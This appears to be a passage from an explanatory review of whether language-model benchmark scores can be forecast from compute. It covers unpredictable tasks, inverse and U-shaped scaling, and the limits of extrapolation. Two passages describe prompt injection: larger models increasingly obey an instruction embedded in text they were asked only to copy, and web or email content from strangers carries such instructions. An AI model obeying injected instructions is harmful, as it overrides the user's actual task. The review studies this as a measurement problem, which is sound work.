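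The researchers tested five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely each score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the right option was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. Dividing that option's probability by the total for all the options reduced this to 40 per cent of questions. Marking answers as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The Brier score is continuous, but it did not restore them because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A continuous score can therefore remove an apparent jump and still be hard to predict.

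Averaging over a whole test may not cancel the errors. If larger models learn that an option sounds plausible before they learn that it is wrong, the errors on many questions can go in the same direction. The probabilities of right and wrong options both tend to rise as compute increases, which suggests that a forecast could model both. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the study didn't extrapolate it.

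The mechanism makes multiple-choice scores noisier, but they can still be forecast. Krajewski and colleagues predicted average accuracy on several such tests to within 3 points, though only over a less than tenfold range of compute.

### How many tasks scale smoothly?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common irregular trends are. They used the models that Gadre and colleagues had trained and plotted the scores on all 46 tasks against the loss on a validation text. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 (39 per cent) met this criterion.

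They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- Inverse: scores got worse as the loss improved.
- Nonmonotonic: scores changed direction.
- Noisy: scores improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: scores had no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: scores stayed low and then rose along an S-shaped curve.

The relation between validation loss and task score also depended on the validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. On HellaSwag, both groups of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on program code, the C4 models seemed to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the order reversed when it was measured on code.

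In these comparisons, changing the validation text changed the models' losses but not their scores. RedPajama contains code, so models trained on it probably have a low loss on code whether or not they are good at CoQA. The reversals are a serious problem for anyone who uses loss to compare training texts. They matter less for forecasts within one training recipe, and they don't affect forecasts that predict accuracy directly from compute.

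Changes in the test set-up could alter the trend too. Lourie and colleagues compared the Gadre results with a 2025 study by Ian Magnusson and colleagues on ten tasks that both had used. Three tasks illustrate the differences:

| Task | Gadre and colleagues' models | Magnusson and colleagues' models |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | changed direction | smooth improvement |
| BoolQ | visible trend | no visible trend |
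| MMLU | improvement | improvement, with a different shape and amount of noise |

The two versions of CommonsenseQA had different numbers of answer options, and the two studies also differed in model design and prompts. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal the trend. Some irregular trends come from faults in the test. Lourie and colleagues left out another task, Social IQa, because the software behind the Gadre results contained an incorrect answer key.

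The share of abilities that can be forecast may be higher than 39 per cent. The models were small, so a task without a trend in this range might have one at larger sizes. The standard for success was also strict, because breakthrough tasks counted as failures even though an S-shaped law such as Krajewski and colleagues' might fit them.

The successful forecasts have the opposite bias. Researchers made them with one fixed recipe, and often for tasks on which small models already beat chance, like the 17 that Gadre and colleagues kept. The two sets of results are compatible, because forecasting works fairly well within one recipe when a task's scores improve smoothly, but a developer can't assume that scores on a new task will do so. Forecasting a broad list of tasks, chosen before anyone had seen the small models' scores, would give a fairer success rate.

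### Tasks on which larger models do worse

On some tasks, scores clearly fall as models are scaled up, which researchers call inverse scaling. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks. They received 99 submissions, tested them on models from several companies trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs, and gave prizes to 11. People found the tasks easy, agreeing with the intended answers at least 98 per cent of the time.

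The researchers propose four causes:

- **Memorised text.** In Memo Trap, the model has to end a famous quotation with a different word. Larger models know the quotation better and are more likely to complete it as usual.
- **Imitation of human mistakes.** Modus Tollens gives the model two statements, such as "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog". It then asks whether it follows that John has no pet. It does, but people often get such inferences wrong, and the training text may contain their mistakes.
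- **An easier task that resembles the real one.** Sig Figs asks for 93,786.33378597 to two significant digits. Some larger models choose 93,786.33, which has two decimal places, over 94,000.
- **Misleading examples.** In Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was sensible. In every example in the prompt, the sensible bets also win, so the model may learn to judge by the result.

The third cause suggests why a downward trend might not last. A small model can do neither the easy task nor the real one, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the easy task instead of the real one, so it consistently gets the question wrong. A model large enough to tell the two apart gets it right, so scores plotted against model size would form a U.

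Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the prize-winning tasks on PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest's original results. As model size increased, scores on six of the 11 tasks fell and then rose, four kept falling, and one kept improving. With one worked example in the prompt, the four falling trends became flat or U-shaped. When prompted to write out their reasoning, PaLM models of every size answered nearly all the Modus Tollens questions correctly.

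An upturn did not mean that the model had solved the task. On several, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest. GPT-4, which used about eight times as much compute as PaLM by Epoch AI's estimate, gave a further test:

| Task | Largest PaLM models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | slight upturn | below chance, and worse than every GPT-3 model |
| Modus Tollens | upturn, but still below the smallest PaLM model | almost perfect |
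| Into the Unknown (choosing the fact that helps to answer a question) | still falling | did well |

The PaLM trend wrongly predicted GPT-4's performance in two of these three cases. PaLM's scores had started to improve on Memo Trap, which GPT-4 failed, but not on Into the Unknown, where GPT-4 did well. GPT-4 was also built differently from PaLM, so size may not be the reason.

The fall in scores on Modus Tollens may reflect a change in the answer models usually give more than a loss of reasoning ability. The correct answer to every question is "Yes", so a small model that always answers "Yes" scores 100 per cent without following the argument. Most models scored either nearly 100 per cent or nearly zero, as they would if they gave almost the same answer every time.

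Scores can also rise and then fall. In the Prompt Injection task, the model has to repeat or capitalise a sentence that contains an instruction, without obeying the instruction. Models improved up to about 10²¹ FLOPs as they learned to copy the pattern. Beyond that they got worse, because they had become better at following instructions and started to obey the one in the sentence.

### Getting worse with more training text

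All these comparisons are between models of different sizes. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, examined whether a single model can get worse at a task as it is trained on more text. They tested the eight Pythia models at eight points in training, between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens, on ten of the contest's tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

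Scores clearly fell with more training on five of the twelve tasks: both versions of TruthfulQA, Memo Trap, Hindsight Neglect and a task that requires breaking a repeated pattern. They fell faster in larger models. On three more tasks, scores showed signs of declining in the largest one or two models. One of these asks the model to copy a sentence without correcting its mistakes. On that task, the 12-billion-parameter model was among the best until late in training and then got worse.

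Training on more tokens can therefore lower scores, just as adding parameters can. However, Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do badly, so their results don't show how common the problem is. They also had only one training run at each model size.

Newer work adds another possible cause. In Zhao, Qin and colleagues' experiments with a counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the size range because larger models succeeded less often, even though the average among successful runs kept rising. With only one run at each size, a researcher could easily mistake this drop for a loss of ability.

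### How far a curve can reach

Even a smooth trend leaves room for large errors, because different curves can fit the same data. Suppose a developer has trained models with 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs and their scores follow the made-up curve that illustrated Krajewski and colleagues' law, which has no ceiling:

−log Q = 0.916 × (C/10²¹)^(−0.185),

where Q is accuracy and C is training compute. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 60 per cent fits almost as well:

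Q = 0.601 / (1 + 0.502 × 0.347^x), with x = log₁₀(C/10²¹).

The second curve is also made up, and it matches the first at three points. The table gives the accuracy predicted by each curve, in per cent.

| Compute (FLOPs) | No ceiling | Ceiling at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 17.6 | 17.4 |
| 10²⁰ | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 32.2 | 32.4 |
| 10²¹ (end of the data) | 40.0 | 40.0 |
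| 10²² | 55.0 | 51.2 |
| 10²³ | 67.7 | 56.7 |
| 10²⁵ | 84.7 | 59.7 |

Within the data, the curves never differ by more than 0.3 points. On a test with 1,000 questions, the sampling error alone is about 1.5 points, so the developer can't tell which curve is right. The curves differ by 11 points at 100 times the largest compute in the data, and by 25 points at 10,000 times.

More small models would help very little. A single run at 10²² FLOPs, where the gap is already 4 points, would narrow the estimate of the ceiling more than dozens of runs below 10²¹. Similarly, in real backtests, the Pythia forecasts for one attempt at GSM8K became reliable only when the data came within about two orders of magnitude of the target.

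The ceiling is hard to estimate because it has little effect until scores come close to it. In the example, the last model in the data has already reached two thirds of the ceiling, but the ceiling still isn't visible in the data. A ceiling may come from errors in the answer key or from gaps in the training text that more compute can't fill. A developer can check the answer key by hand, but can't easily check for those gaps before training the model.

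Both curves also assume that the recipe stays the same. A model with 100 times the compute will usually come out a few years later, when a fitted limit may be out of date, as Zhang and colleagues found in competition mathematics. More small runs with the old recipe can't reduce the error from a new recipe, which is separate from the error in the curve.

### From scores to behaviour in use

A correct forecast of a benchmark score may still say little about how useful the model will be. The ten-step example shows one reason. Compare two models on a test with ten-step problems and on a job that takes 100 steps, again assuming that one mistake ruins the result:

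| Accuracy per step | Ten-step test | 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Although the test is nearly solved in both cases, the 9-point gain raises the success rate on the job by more than 50 points. The calculation underestimates the success rate of a model that can notice and repair its mistakes, and overestimates it if the steps of a real job are harder than those of the test. Developers who want to predict success on long jobs therefore have to measure it on such jobs directly.

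Benchmarks also leave out situations that come up in use. A model that reads web pages or email may encounter instructions from strangers, as in Prompt Injection, and its average score on school and science questions would not show that it had become more likely to obey them. Michaelov and Bergen therefore recommend that people retest a model on their own tasks whenever its developer trains it further, even if its general scores have gone up.
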